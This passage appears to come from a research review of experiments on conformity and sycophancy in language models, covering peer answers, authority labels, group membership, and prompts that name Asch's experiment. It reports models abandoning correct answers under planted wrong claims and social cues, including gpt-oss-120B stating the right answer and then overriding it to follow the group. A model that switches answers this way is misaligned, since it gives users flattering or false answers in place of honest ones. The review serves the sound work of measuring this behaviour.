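| Six lines with different wording | 65.9% |
| A wrong option chosen at random | 60.7% |
| A "corrupted log" containing the answer | 67.7% |
| An unknown webpage containing the answer | 74.8% |
| A retrieved reference containing the answer | 80.4% |

Paraphrasing the lines barely changed the rate, so the effect does not require word-for-word repetition. A wrong option chosen at random was nearly as effective as the wrong option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The retrieved reference was as effective as the expert panel even though it mentioned no person, which suggests that the panel's advantage comes from looking like good evidence rather than from being human.

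The result was less clear when Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were not shown the answer options and had to answer in their own words, with another model judging whether they were correct. Unattributed lines produced a harmful revision rate of 75.4%, but a request to double-check alone produced about 49%. The difference was 26.5 points, compared with 56 in the main experiment. The baseline may be high partly because the judge misread some reworded answers. The expert panel added only 2.1 points in this test.

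The expert panel differs from the unattributed lines in both its introduction and its labels. To separate the two effects, Hu and Qu kept the neutral introduction and added only labels such as "Expert 1:" to the lines. On questions where the model's initial confidence was below 90%, the labels added 1.9 points, and the introduction about a panel of professors added a further 8.8. The labels raised the rate in only 13 of 41 combinations of model and dataset. Describing the source in the introduction can evidently matter more than labeling each answer, so researchers need to match introductions as carefully as the lines.

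In the cleanest comparison, six identical lines follow a clause describing their source, and only that clause changes. Hu and Qu ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two of the datasets.

| Description of the source | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| A person | 91.5% |
| A database | 85.3% |
| An expert | 98.7% |
| A retrieved reference | 98.9% |
| An unrelated random string | 52.0% |

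With no description, the rate was so high that attributing the text to an expert or a reference could hardly raise it. Describing the text as a random, irrelevant string cut the rate by 45 points, which shows that the models do take account of what the prompt tells them about the text. Even so, 52.0% of correct answers became wrong, far more than the 11.3% for the same two models after reminder lines on the same datasets.

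### One line repeated, or several speakers

To separate the number of assertions from the number of speakers, Hu and Qu either repeated one unattributed line or gave each line a different named speaker. They used the same two models and datasets as in the one-clause test.

| Number of lines | Different speakers | Same line, no speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 81.4% |
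| 6 | 62.7% | 74.7% |

A single unattributed line had the largest effect, and repeating it weakened the effect. Repetition therefore can't explain the result, even though the paper often describes it as an effect of repeated text. Hu and Qu suggest that one line works as a concise cue, while many identical lines start to look like interference.

Adding a second speaker raised the rate by 16 points, whereas adding a second copy of the unattributed line lowered it by 9. The unattributed line was still more effective at every count, but the source increment depended on the number of lines, going from minus 40 points with one line to minus 12 with six.

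Both tests included a control with six unattributed copies of the wrong answer, using the same models and datasets, but the rate was 97.0% in one and 74.7% in the other. The text around the copies probably differed. This 22-point gap is larger than the expert panel's whole increment, so an increment measured with one wording needs to be checked with other wordings.

### When attribution lowers the quality of an answer

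An experiment with free-text answers seems to contradict these results. The judging study by Guerra, Qu and Hu grew out of an earlier version, Guerra and Hu (2026), *The Evaluator Is Part of the Experiment*, which also measured what peers do to the model writing the answer. Each of four open models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, then answered again with its first answer still in the conversation. The second prompt took one of three forms:

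- In the no-peer condition, it only asked for an answer again.
- In the content-only condition, it included a candidate answer without attributing it to a peer.
- In the peer-presented condition, six named speakers gave the same candidate answer, either with or without labels of authority.

The last two conditions had correct, wrong and mixed versions. All the second answers to a question started from the same first answer. This was necessary because only 54% of first answers matched when Guerra and Hu repeated a run with the same settings, even under greedy decoding.

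Four models then rated the answers without seeing the peers, and a statistical model converted the ratings to a quality scale. Known correct answers score +1.5 on this scale and known wrong ones score −1.5, so a complete switch from right to wrong would lower the score by 3 points. The paper's appendix splits the effect of wrong peers into two parts, the change from answers given with no peers to content-only answers and the further change when named speakers present the content. Each pair in the table lists the content effect first.

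| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.05, −0.14 | −0.21, −0.26 | −0.32, −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.03, −0.21 | −0.01, −0.34 | −0.05, −0.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.03, −0.14 | −0.06, −0.23 | −0.12, −0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24, −0.07 | −0.42, −0.03 | −0.49, −0.12 |

Across the twelve combinations, the wrong content lowered quality by an average of 0.17, and the peer presentation lowered it by a further 0.19. Nearly all of the decline in Mistral's answers came from the presentation, while most of the decline in Llama's came from the content. Answering again without peers had little effect, between −0.02 and +0.14.

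The peer presentation combines several changes, including names, repetition and authority labels. To separate some of these, Guerra and Hu added a condition in the revised version, written with Qu, that repeated the candidate answer six times without names. Repetition changed the average rating by between −0.008 and +0.022 on the judges' 1-to-5 scale. Attributing the repeated answer to named people lowered the average rating by 0.07 on TruthfulQA, 0.14 on MMLU-Pro and 0.15 on ARC-Challenge, and authority labels lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.04. Ratings of known right and wrong answers differed by only 1.6 points under the same conditions, so the drop from attribution is equivalent to about 5% to 9% of answers switching from right to wrong.

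Hu and Qu, by contrast, found that answers attributed to numbered people did less harm than unattributed lines. The models and questions can't explain the conflict, because their six models included all four used here and both studies used the same questions from these three benchmarks. The prompts may explain part of it, because named speakers are more like the conversational peers than like "Person 1", and the conversational peers shifted more probability onto the wrong answer than the unattributed lines did.

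The difference in outcomes probably explains more, because an answer can get worse without reversing its position. In one case, a model first answered that a single magpie is a sign of bad luck in folklore but that this is only a superstition. After seeing peers' wrong answers, it dropped the caveat and advised greeting the bird to ward off the bad luck. On TruthfulQA, among the answers that a flip count would record as unchanged after the model saw wrong peer answers, 9.0% lost at least one rating point.

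Peer presentation also lowered the quality ratings in all twelve combinations when all the peers were correct, which conformity to a wrong answer cannot explain. Meanwhile, a separate classifier's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.80 with no peers to 0.91 with correct ones. The ratings therefore seem to reflect some loss of quality that has little to do with whether the model followed its peers. The models also rank differently in the two studies. Numbered people raised Llama's harmful revision rate above the unattributed level, but peer presentation with wrong answers affected Llama's quality less than any other model's.

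The entailment classifier's estimate of support for the peers' wrong claim is closer to a flip rate. On TruthfulQA, average support was 14.2% with no peers, 25.5% with wrong peers and 39.7% when those peers were also labeled as authorities. The labels added 14.2 points, although they had barely changed the quality ratings. The expert panel added a similar 12.9 points in the multiple-choice experiment, but this may be a coincidence, because the panel added only 2.1 points when Hu and Qu hid the options. The published entailment scores do not cover the content-only condition, so we can't tell from them whether named speakers increase support for a wrong claim or only make answers worse in other ways.

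### Does the control hide a speaker?

The sentence "The following text appeared before your final answer" names no source, but a model might still attribute the text to the user, to a developer supplying an answer key, or to its own earlier output. The control would then replace a named source with an implied one, and the 66.5% would include deference to it.

Hu and Qu respond that the rate stays high when the answer appears in a webpage or a corrupted log. This is good evidence that a human speaker isn't necessary, but weaker evidence that the models inferred no source, since a webpage is also a source.

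They also argue that the model cannot be assuming a hidden speaker behind the unattributed lines, because in the one-clause test these lines already had a rate near the top with no source mentioned. That rate, 97.0%, is evidence against the model assuming an ordinary person, since the rate should then have been closer to the 91.5% for "a person". But the result is also what we would see if the model assumed a source it trusts, such as an expert or a reference work, because the rates for both are within two points of 97.0%.

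The models' explanations do not show whether they assumed a speaker when the prompt mentioned none. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify harmful revisions, only 2.9% of the explanations in the no-speaker condition referred to other people or a consensus. But only 12.1% did so when the prompt listed numbered people, and 22.5% when it listed experts. Nearly all the rest gave reasons about the subject of the question, so a model that had assumed a speaker would probably not have mentioned one either.

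The control therefore removes the named speaker but not every source a model might infer, which matches Hu and Qu's definition. It can show that the named peers do not account for the whole conformity rate, but the remainder may still include social influence because the prompt still comes from a user.

### Is following an unattributed answer reasonable?

Hu and Qu consider most of the effect informational because they suspect that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and weigh it according to its source. This might be sensible, since text in a prompt is often there because it is useful.

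The six models initially answered about 46% of the questions correctly. By a rough calculation from the observed revision rates, six unattributed lines would raise accuracy to 68% if they were always right and lower it to 19% if they were always wrong. If the lines were equally reliable on every question, they would raise accuracy when right more than about 54% of the time, which is not a demanding standard for weak models on hard questions. But for a model that starts at 90%, the same revision rates would reduce accuracy to 73% even if the lines were always right, because a quarter of its correct answers would still become wrong.

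The models also gave the text more weight than its description could justify. Even when a model initially gave its correct answer a probability above 99%, unattributed lines changed between 52% and 70% of answers. Across all harmful revisions, the models initially gave the correct answer an average probability of 90% and the option that the lines supported 6%. That option then gained an average of 79 percentage points. In a case with these average values, the odds would move from 15 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to almost 6 to 1 against it. By Bayes' rule, only evidence about 85 times as likely to appear if the new answer is right as if the old one is would justify that change. An excellent reference work might meet that standard, but text of unknown origin does not, and a random string provides no evidence.

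Newer models seem to be less influenced by a bare claim when they have other sources to compare it with. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six reasoning models several sources that disagreed and measured each source's share of the influence on the output. A source that only made a claim had no more than an equal share. When it added sound methods and valid statistics, its share rose as high as 77% to 92% in marketing and public health. Impossible statistics raised its share nearly as much in those two fields, though the models partly discounted them in a third. So the models responded to signs of evidence but often failed to check whether the evidence made sense.

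### Larger and newer models

The largest model Hu and Qu tested has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models are likely to have. Within the Qwen family, the harmful revision rate under unattributed lines rose with model size, from 62.1% to 73.3% to 91.8%, so larger models are not always more resistant. However, the range of sizes is narrow, and all six models answered without reasoning first.

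There appears to be no published replication of the unattributed-answer control on current frontier models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested such models but always attributed the competing word to participants. The frontier models resisted a word far in meaning from their preferred word, while Hu and Qu's small models gave up 60.7% of their correct answers for a wrong option chosen at random. This suggests that stronger models may adopt an asserted answer only if it is plausible, but sentence completion and exam questions are too different for a firm comparison.

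The closest test on large commercial models attributes the answer to a single source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions, where X was a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note changed between 45% and 88% of initially correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In the open models, a factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers, so adding text alone does not explain the effect.

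The study also shows that the source can matter a lot. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-27B favoured the wrong answer in 72% of cases when it came from the verified source and 52% when it came from the user. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 75% and 25%. These gaps are larger than the average increment for Hu and Qu's expert panel. Kumar and Chopra then shifted the internal activations of three open models from the pattern typical of a source towards that of a user, without changing the prompt. This removed 55% to 61% of the gap, which is good evidence that the models represent who made the claim and that this representation affects their answers.

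Other labels have little effect. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave 41 model versions a proposed answer to each of 60 reasoning questions and described it as the model's own, another assistant's or anonymous. In the main group of 18 versions, when the proposed answer was wrong, final accuracy was 0.1 points higher under the model's own label than under another assistant's, and 1.4 points lower than under the anonymous one. Accuracy was therefore about 1.5 points lower when the answer was attributed to another assistant than when it was anonymous.

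"Another assistant" is a much weaker recommendation than "the verified source", which may be enough to explain the contrast. The type of question could also matter, because a model can work through a logic puzzle and reject a wrong answer whoever gave it, but it has to recall a trivia fact and can't check it. Satla and Nagaraj similarly suggest that strong evidence in the task may override the effect of a label, and they propose repeating the test with questions on which the evidence is less decisive. Neither study shows how much of the effect of a note attributed to a verified source would remain if the attribution were removed. Repeating Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions with the note shortened to "The answer is [X]" could measure this.

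## What majorities, authority and group belonging add

When a prompt names its speakers, researchers can test which features of those speakers matter by keeping the question and the peers' answer fixed and changing one thing, such as the peers' expertise, how many of them agree, or whether the target model belongs to their group. The prompts then differ by only a few words, so length and repetition explain little of any difference in the answers. However, most of these experiments have a speaker in every condition, as Hu and Qu point out. Such experiments can show that experts have more influence than friends, but not how much influence friends add compared with the same answer with no speaker named.

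### Friends, experts and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, added one sentence, such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO", to yes-or-no questions. The group consisted of domain experts, friends or other LLMs, and had one, three, five or nine members. Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 each answered 300 questions from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgment) at temperature 0. The group was right on a random half of the questions.

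The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer, first alone and then after a wrong group of nine.

| Questions | Alone (range across models) | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

On a yes-or-no question, a model that ignores its peers still matches their wrong answer whenever it would have been wrong alone. Beyond this baseline, nine other models raised the rate of matching the wrong answer on BoolQ by only about 5 percentage points, while nine experts raised it by about 25. The effect of friends was within 2 points of the effect of other models on all three datasets.

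For Llama on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probabilities the model gave its answers. When nine friends gave the same wrong answer, the model's odds for that answer rose by a factor of about 10 on average, compared with about 40 for nine other models and about 2,900 for nine experts. Even a tenfold change rarely altered the model's answer, because the model usually favored one answer strongly. The study did not test showing the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, so the tenfold change may come entirely from the mention of that answer.

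In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers in the same prompt. On BoolQ, the models changed 7.1% of their solo answers when the human was an expert, and 91% of those changes were to the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, they changed 4.1%, and only 40% of those changes were to the friend's answer.

A single specialist has a much smaller effect than nine experts. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models yes-or-no questions along with the medical, scientific or legal text needed to answer them. The models then saw disagreement from either "another assistant" or an assistant specialized in the field. In the cleanest test, on about 250 questions, both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, and only the description of the source changed. The specialist label raised the share of reversed answers by 4.8 percentage points for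 GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the pooled increase was 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

The models seem to treat the label partly as a sign of reliability. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of its answers when an expert disagreed, but only 1.4% when the prompt added that the expert might be wrong. This drop is consistent with informational influence, though the added words also hint that the model should keep its answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that misleading endorsements from highly credible personas lowered the accuracy of reasoning models too.

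Tang and Lin also calculated when revision raises accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If a share *a* of the first answers is correct, the model must change wrong answers at more than a/(1 − a) times the rate at which it changes correct ones. In one version of the identical-argument test, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were correct, so it needed a ratio above 11. After the specialist's argument it changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones, a ratio of 2.5, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. Most of that loss came from the disagreement and the argument, and about 5 points came from the specialist label.

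### How six peers divide, and who has a title

In one experiment, Qu and colleagues varied whether the peers agreed with each other and whether one of them had authority. Four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions in the two-round format. The second prompt included answers from six named peers, such as "Mary: I go with (B)." The peers were unanimously right, unanimously wrong or divided, and in half of the prompts one of them had a title such as "team leader" or "research director".

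Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but their comparison exaggerates the difference because it measures each unanimous group against a divided group that already favors the correct answer. Three of the divided group's six members back the correct answer, and the other three each back a different wrong one. Replacing this group with a unanimous wrong one takes three votes from the correct answer and adds five to a wrong answer, whereas replacing it with a unanimous correct one adds only three votes to the correct answer.

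A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the models first got wrong. On these, the models followed a unanimous group about equally often whether it was right or wrong. They switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time when all six peers agreed on a wrong option, and 52.7% of the time when all six agreed on the correct one. The first figure may be too low, because some models had already chosen the peers' wrong option and could not switch to it.

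The averages also combine very different models. Unanimous wrong peers made Qwen2.5-7B give up 95.5% of its correct answers, compared with 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

Members' titles mattered less than whether the group agreed. Giving one member of a divided group a title raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the beneficial rate from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, giving one member a title raised the harmful rate by only 2 points. Hu and Qu's expert panel added 12.9 points over an unattributed answer, but all six of its members were experts.

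A further test by Qu and colleagues seems to show a much larger effect of titles, but it also changed how many peers backed each answer. They gave titles to between one and five of the six peers and had the ordinary peers back the opposite answer. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the share of answers that switched to their side rose by about 30 percentage points when they were right and 28 when they were wrong. The opposition shrank from five peers to one over the same range, so the models might have moved just as far if nobody had a title. Running the same splits without titles would separate the two effects.

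The study has no re-ask or unattributed-answer control, but in one condition all six peers only expressed uncertainty, with lines such as "I cannot decide." The models still changed 25.3% of their answers, compared with 63.0% after unanimous wrong peers. The difference is good evidence that the peers' answers matter and not just their presence. The uncertain peers are not a content-free placebo, though, because their hesitation suggests that the question is hard. The models' stated confidence fell by an average of 2.9 points on a 10-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B changed 44.0% of its answers after six uncertain peers, more than the 39.4% it changed after six peers who took sides and split evenly.

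### The share of peers who disagree

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, varied only the numbers in a fixed prompt. In the prompt, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about green energy, mandatory vaccination or responsible AI, told it that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No", and gave the percentages of its ten peers who had given the same or the opposite answer. They then asked for a final answer, "taking into account your peers' responses". The share of peers who disagreed ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each version dozens of times at temperature 1.

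The prompts were otherwise identical, so added text cannot explain why the model switched more often as disagreement grew. The increase followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare this with theories in which people adopt an opinion once enough others hold it.

The switching rate can follow an S-shaped curve as dissenters are added even when each one has the same effect on the log odds of switching. The shape alone therefore does not show that peers become more influential once they reach a critical number. Suppose that each additional dissenter adds 0.8 to the log odds, and that the odds are even at seven dissenters out of ten. Going from no dissenters to one raises the switching rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, while going from six to seven raises it from 31% to 50%.

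The level of disagreement at which Gemini switched half of the time depended on the kind of question and on the starting answer. These are the thresholds for green energy:

| Question about | Starting from "Yes" | Starting from "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert interpret these differences as an asymmetry in persuasion that resembles human biases. A simpler explanation is that the "previous" answers were assigned to the model rather than its own. Gemini may tend to answer "Yes" when asked whether it values green energy's benefits for society, and "No" when asked whether it has a positive feeling about green energy, since chatbots often deny having feelings. It would then switch to its default answer more readily than away from it, as Huang and Zhang's models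 did. Asking each question without peers or an assigned answer would have shown what the model's default answer was.

The thresholds also vary between models. On the green energy questions with an economic angle, GPT-4o-mini typically switched at 40% to 50% disagreement, when at least half of its supposed peers still agreed with it. Following the majority cannot explain these switches. The assigned answer, the mention of disagreement or the instruction to take the peers into account could all have contributed, but the study has no re-ask control to measure their effects.

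### Belonging to an arbitrary group

A peer's title or a large majority can be evidence about the right answer, but membership of an arbitrary group should not be. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani assigned 12 open models to "Group Blue" and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The peers belonged to either Group Blue or Group Green, and the prompt gave no reason for the division. The nine sets of questions included a text version of Asch's line task. The table shows how often the models switched from their solo answer to the peers' wrong one.

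| Peers | Answer only | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No groups mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Group Blue (the model's own) | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Group Green | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The most reliable comparison is between Blue and Green peers, because the condition without groups also lacks the sentence that assigns the model to a group. Changing the colour on the peers' labels made a difference of 12.2 points. Swapping the colours gave almost the same results, so the effect was not simply a bias towards the word "Blue". The effect is much smaller than in people, whose conformity in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues was 58% when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

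When a member of the other group gave the correct answer, the models' conformity to a wrong majority from their own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over three kinds of group. This is also hard to explain if the models treated opinions as evidence, because support for the correct answer should have made them conform less. Asch found that a single correct partner sharply reduced conformity in people.

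Reasoning shrank the gap between Blue and Green to 3.2 points, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models judged the peers' answers better. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers were unanimously wrong, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when they were unanimously correct.

### A vote with no right answer

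The strongest case for normative influence comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, in which Bito and colleagues use a question with no correct answer. The target model attends a meeting of 20 that must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers give the model a "private preference" for one fruit and tell it that several other participants prefer the other. In the main comparison, they use one sentence to tell the model either that the ballot is secret or that everyone in the group will see each person's name and vote.

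That sentence contains no information about fruit. The peers' opinions are the same in both versions and are equally good evidence of what the group would like. A model that used them only as evidence would have no reason to follow them more often in public. Deutsch and Gerard used partitions on the same principle, but their students were judging lines, so those who went along with the group could have believed it was right.

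Bito and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They ran each condition 120 times and averaged the results over both fruits. Three more pairs of sentences changed the consequences of the vote, the relationship with the peers, or what the peers knew.

| Change in the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| Named ballot instead of a secret one | 4 of 6 |
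| Vote will count in a performance review, instead of not counting | 5 of 6 |
| Peers are regular teammates, instead of strangers | 4 of 6 |
| Peers have seen the room, instead of not having seen it | 5 of 6 |

Only the last change was meant to make the peers better informed, and it serves as a comparison. The change to regular teammates is ambiguous, because a model might consider familiar colleagues more reliable than strangers. The named ballot and the performance review are less ambiguous. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted in a review.

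Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any of the four changes, although in Qu and colleagues' study it abandoned 79.6% of its correct answers when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one. It may have treated the sentence assigning it a preference as an instruction on how to vote. If so, assigning a preference can hide conformity that the model would show if it had chosen the answer itself.

Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, so the 120 runs mainly repeated the same few prompts. They show how consistently a model responds to one wording, but not whether the effect would hold for a different wording or decision.

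Bito and colleagues' other tests give weaker support. Four of the six models followed a speaker more often if earlier discussions showed other participants endorsing that speaker. This effect could be informational, since someone whose proposals usually win support may have good judgment. The shirt-colour test was meant to rule that out, but only three models followed a speaker more often when the speaker wore the same colour as the influential speaker. One did the opposite and two never conformed. If colour had no effect and each of the four models that conformed was equally likely to go either way, three or more would go in the predicted direction 31% of the time.

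### Whether the setting works as an instruction

A model could conform more in a named ballot without anything like a wish for approval. It might treat the sentence about the ballot being named as a hint about how whoever wrote the prompt wants it to behave, even though that sentence contains no instruction to agree with anyone. The sentence about the performance review doesn't specify which vote the reviewers would reward, and a manager might prefer independent judgment, so the model has to supply the assumption that agreement would be rewarded.

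An implied instruction is harder to rule out, especially in the conditions meant to remove social pressure. A prompt that mentions a "private preference" and then states that nobody will see the vote can read as permission to follow that preference. The two ballots might then differ because the secret one lowers conformity, not because the named one raises it. A prompt with neither ballot's sentence would show which, but Bito and colleagues did not include one.

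One of their results suggests that such permission matters. Llama-3.1-70B voted with its peers every time under the named ballot, so a review could not have raised its conformity. Yet it is among the five models that conformed more when the vote counted in a review than when it did not. If the number of peers was the same, telling the model that the vote would not count must have lowered its conformity.

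Changing who sees the vote would be a better test. The prompt could say that each vote will be seen by the group, by an outside auditor who does not know the peers' opinions, or by nobody. If the models respond to the peers' approval, they should conform more only when the group sees the vote. If any mention of being observed works as a cue to agree, mentioning the auditor should increase conformity by a similar amount. The experimenter could also keep the named ballot but remove the peers' opinions. The votes should then match the assigned preference, unless the sentence about the named ballot changes them by itself.

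Even these tests could not distinguish a model that seeks approval from one that predicts how an employee in the story would vote. Bito and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms in Llama-3.1-70B by comparing how the named ballot and the better-informed peers changed its activations. Up to about layer 25, the two changes pointed in different directions. But one pair of sentences is about ballots and the other is about wall colour and lighting, so their activations would probably differ even if the model had no separate mechanism for normative influence.

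The experiment shows that the social setting can change a model's vote even when the setting provides no evidence about the options, but it does not show why.

### Two sides in one prompt

Research on deference to users offers a way to equalise the text supporting each answer. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) presents a factual question as a bet: "I said that A while my friend said that B", followed by "Who wins the bet?" Each answer appears once, in almost the same words, so neither gains from length or repetition. The user is right in half of the prompts, and each claim comes first in half. An unbiased model should therefore award the user 50% of the bets, even if it makes mistakes.

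They gave four models 100 questions from TruthfulQA and repeated each prompt 50 times at temperature 0. The results below are averages of their published rates.

| Model | Bets awarded to the user | Increase when the user's claim came second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.1% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 3.7 points |
| Mistral Large | 45.3% | 5.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.1% | 2.5 points |

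The order of the claims mattered as well as who made them, and it made a large difference for Gemini. A control bet between two friends confirmed that Gemini and Mistral favoured whichever claim came second. This bias could also explain why Bajaj and Tiganj's models moved towards another LLM more often than towards a friend, since the published example of their prompt puts the human's answer first and the LLM's second. It cannot explain why the models favoured experts, whose answers were in the same position as the friends' answers.

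Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that Claude and Mistral overcompensate for their usual deference when siding with the user would harm someone else. When the user only asked whether an answer was right, with no bet involved, neither model was biased against the user. But in the bet, the models had to reply "You" or "Friend", so a preference for the word "Friend" would produce the same result. Having the models choose between two numbered claims would remove this problem.

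A prompt could adapt the design to peers by stating that six experts chose A and six students chose B. Other versions would swap which group comes first and which group is right. Comparing the versions would measure the two groups' relative influence but not their total influence, because two equally persuasive groups would cancel out and appear to have no effect.

### One claim as a question, a statement or a conviction

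*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) kept the content of a message fixed and varied how firmly it asserted a claim. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They rewrote each question, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"). They also attributed the beliefs and convictions to "the user" and negated every claim, which made 11 versions of each question and 440 prompts.

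GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. Two models rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15, based on features such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored 24 percentage points lower on this scale than replies to the other versions of the prompts.

The versions resemble the ladder of conditions for peer experiments. The question raises a claim without asserting it, the statement asserts it without mentioning anyone's belief, and the other versions add a person who holds it. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, moving from a question to a statement raised sycophancy by 2.79, from a statement to a belief by 0.86, and from a belief to a conviction by 0.10. Most of the effect came from asserting the claim, which is similar to Hu and Qu's finding that an unattributed answer has most of the effect of an attributed one.

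However, the first step is partly due to how the measure works. A neutral question states no opinion for the reply to agree with or flatter, so the reply will almost always score low. The later steps are easier to interpret because every version contains a claim. Among these, first-person wording scored 0.22 higher than the same belief or conviction attributed to "the user".

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem with the first step, because an experimenter can count switches to B whether or not the prompt says B is correct. A matched set for a peer experiment could use "Is the answer B?", "The answer is B", "Person 1 believes that the answer is B" and "Person 1 is convinced that the answer is B". Most conformity experiments omit the first version, which would show how many answers change when the prompt draws attention to B without claiming that it is right.

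## Whether the model recognises the experiment

A model trained on descriptions of Asch's conformity experiment may reproduce the result when a prompt resembles the experiment, even if the peer answers in the prompt have no influence as evidence or as social pressure.

Placebo prompts cannot rule out that the model recognises the experiment, because they omit the peers who make the prompt resemble Asch's conformity experiments. To measure recognition, a researcher has to keep the peers and vary how easily the model could connect the prompt with Asch.

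### Naming the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that adapts classic psychology experiments for language models. In the conformity test, five scripted participants write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the target model answers. Bose varied three features of the prompt independently:

- **Label.** The opening instructions either told the model that it was a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or described a routine group task.
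- **Task.** The model either compared the lengths of lines, as in the textbook, or matched strings of symbols, an invented task with the same structure.
- **Persona.** The instructions either gave no persona, described the model as warm, cooperative and valuing group harmony, or described it as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With no persona, they followed the group at these rates, each based on 120 answers:

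| Model | Task | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Symbols | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Symbols | 0.0% | 39.2% |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, almost no answers followed the group. Naming it made no difference to the Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B then gave the group's wrong answer on five out of six line comparisons.

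In the responses that followed the group, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so it had not misread the lines. In one case it wrote that it was following the consensus although the correct line was 15 units long. It conformed more than twice as often as Asch's published figure of 37%, so it was not reproducing that figure either. Its behaviour was closer to the simplified lesson that people conform.

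### Why a label may work as an instruction

The words "conformity experiment" name the behaviour being studied, and "replication" suggests that the experimenter hopes to reproduce the original result. A model that knew nothing about Asch could still infer from these words that it should agree with the group. Bose acknowledges this possibility and treats recognition as only one interpretation of the result.

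The unnamed condition is more informative about recognition because the model would have to identify the experiment itself. The condition included both the line task and a group that unanimously gave the wrong answer, yet gpt-oss-120B never conformed. Either it did not recognise the experiment, or recognising it was not enough to change its answers.

However, two results are hard to explain if the label was only an instruction to agree. First, the label was the same for both tasks, but gpt-oss-120B conformed about half as often with symbols as with lines, so the familiar task seems to have strengthened the label's effect. Bose used only one invented task, though, and it may differ from the line task in other ways. Second, naming a study did not always produce its famous result. In another part of the benchmark, gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect (the tendency to continue a failing project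 because of what it has already cost), whether or not the prompt named the effect.

The agreeable persona changed the picture for the Llama models. These rates come from prompts that also named the experiment:

| Model | Lines | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
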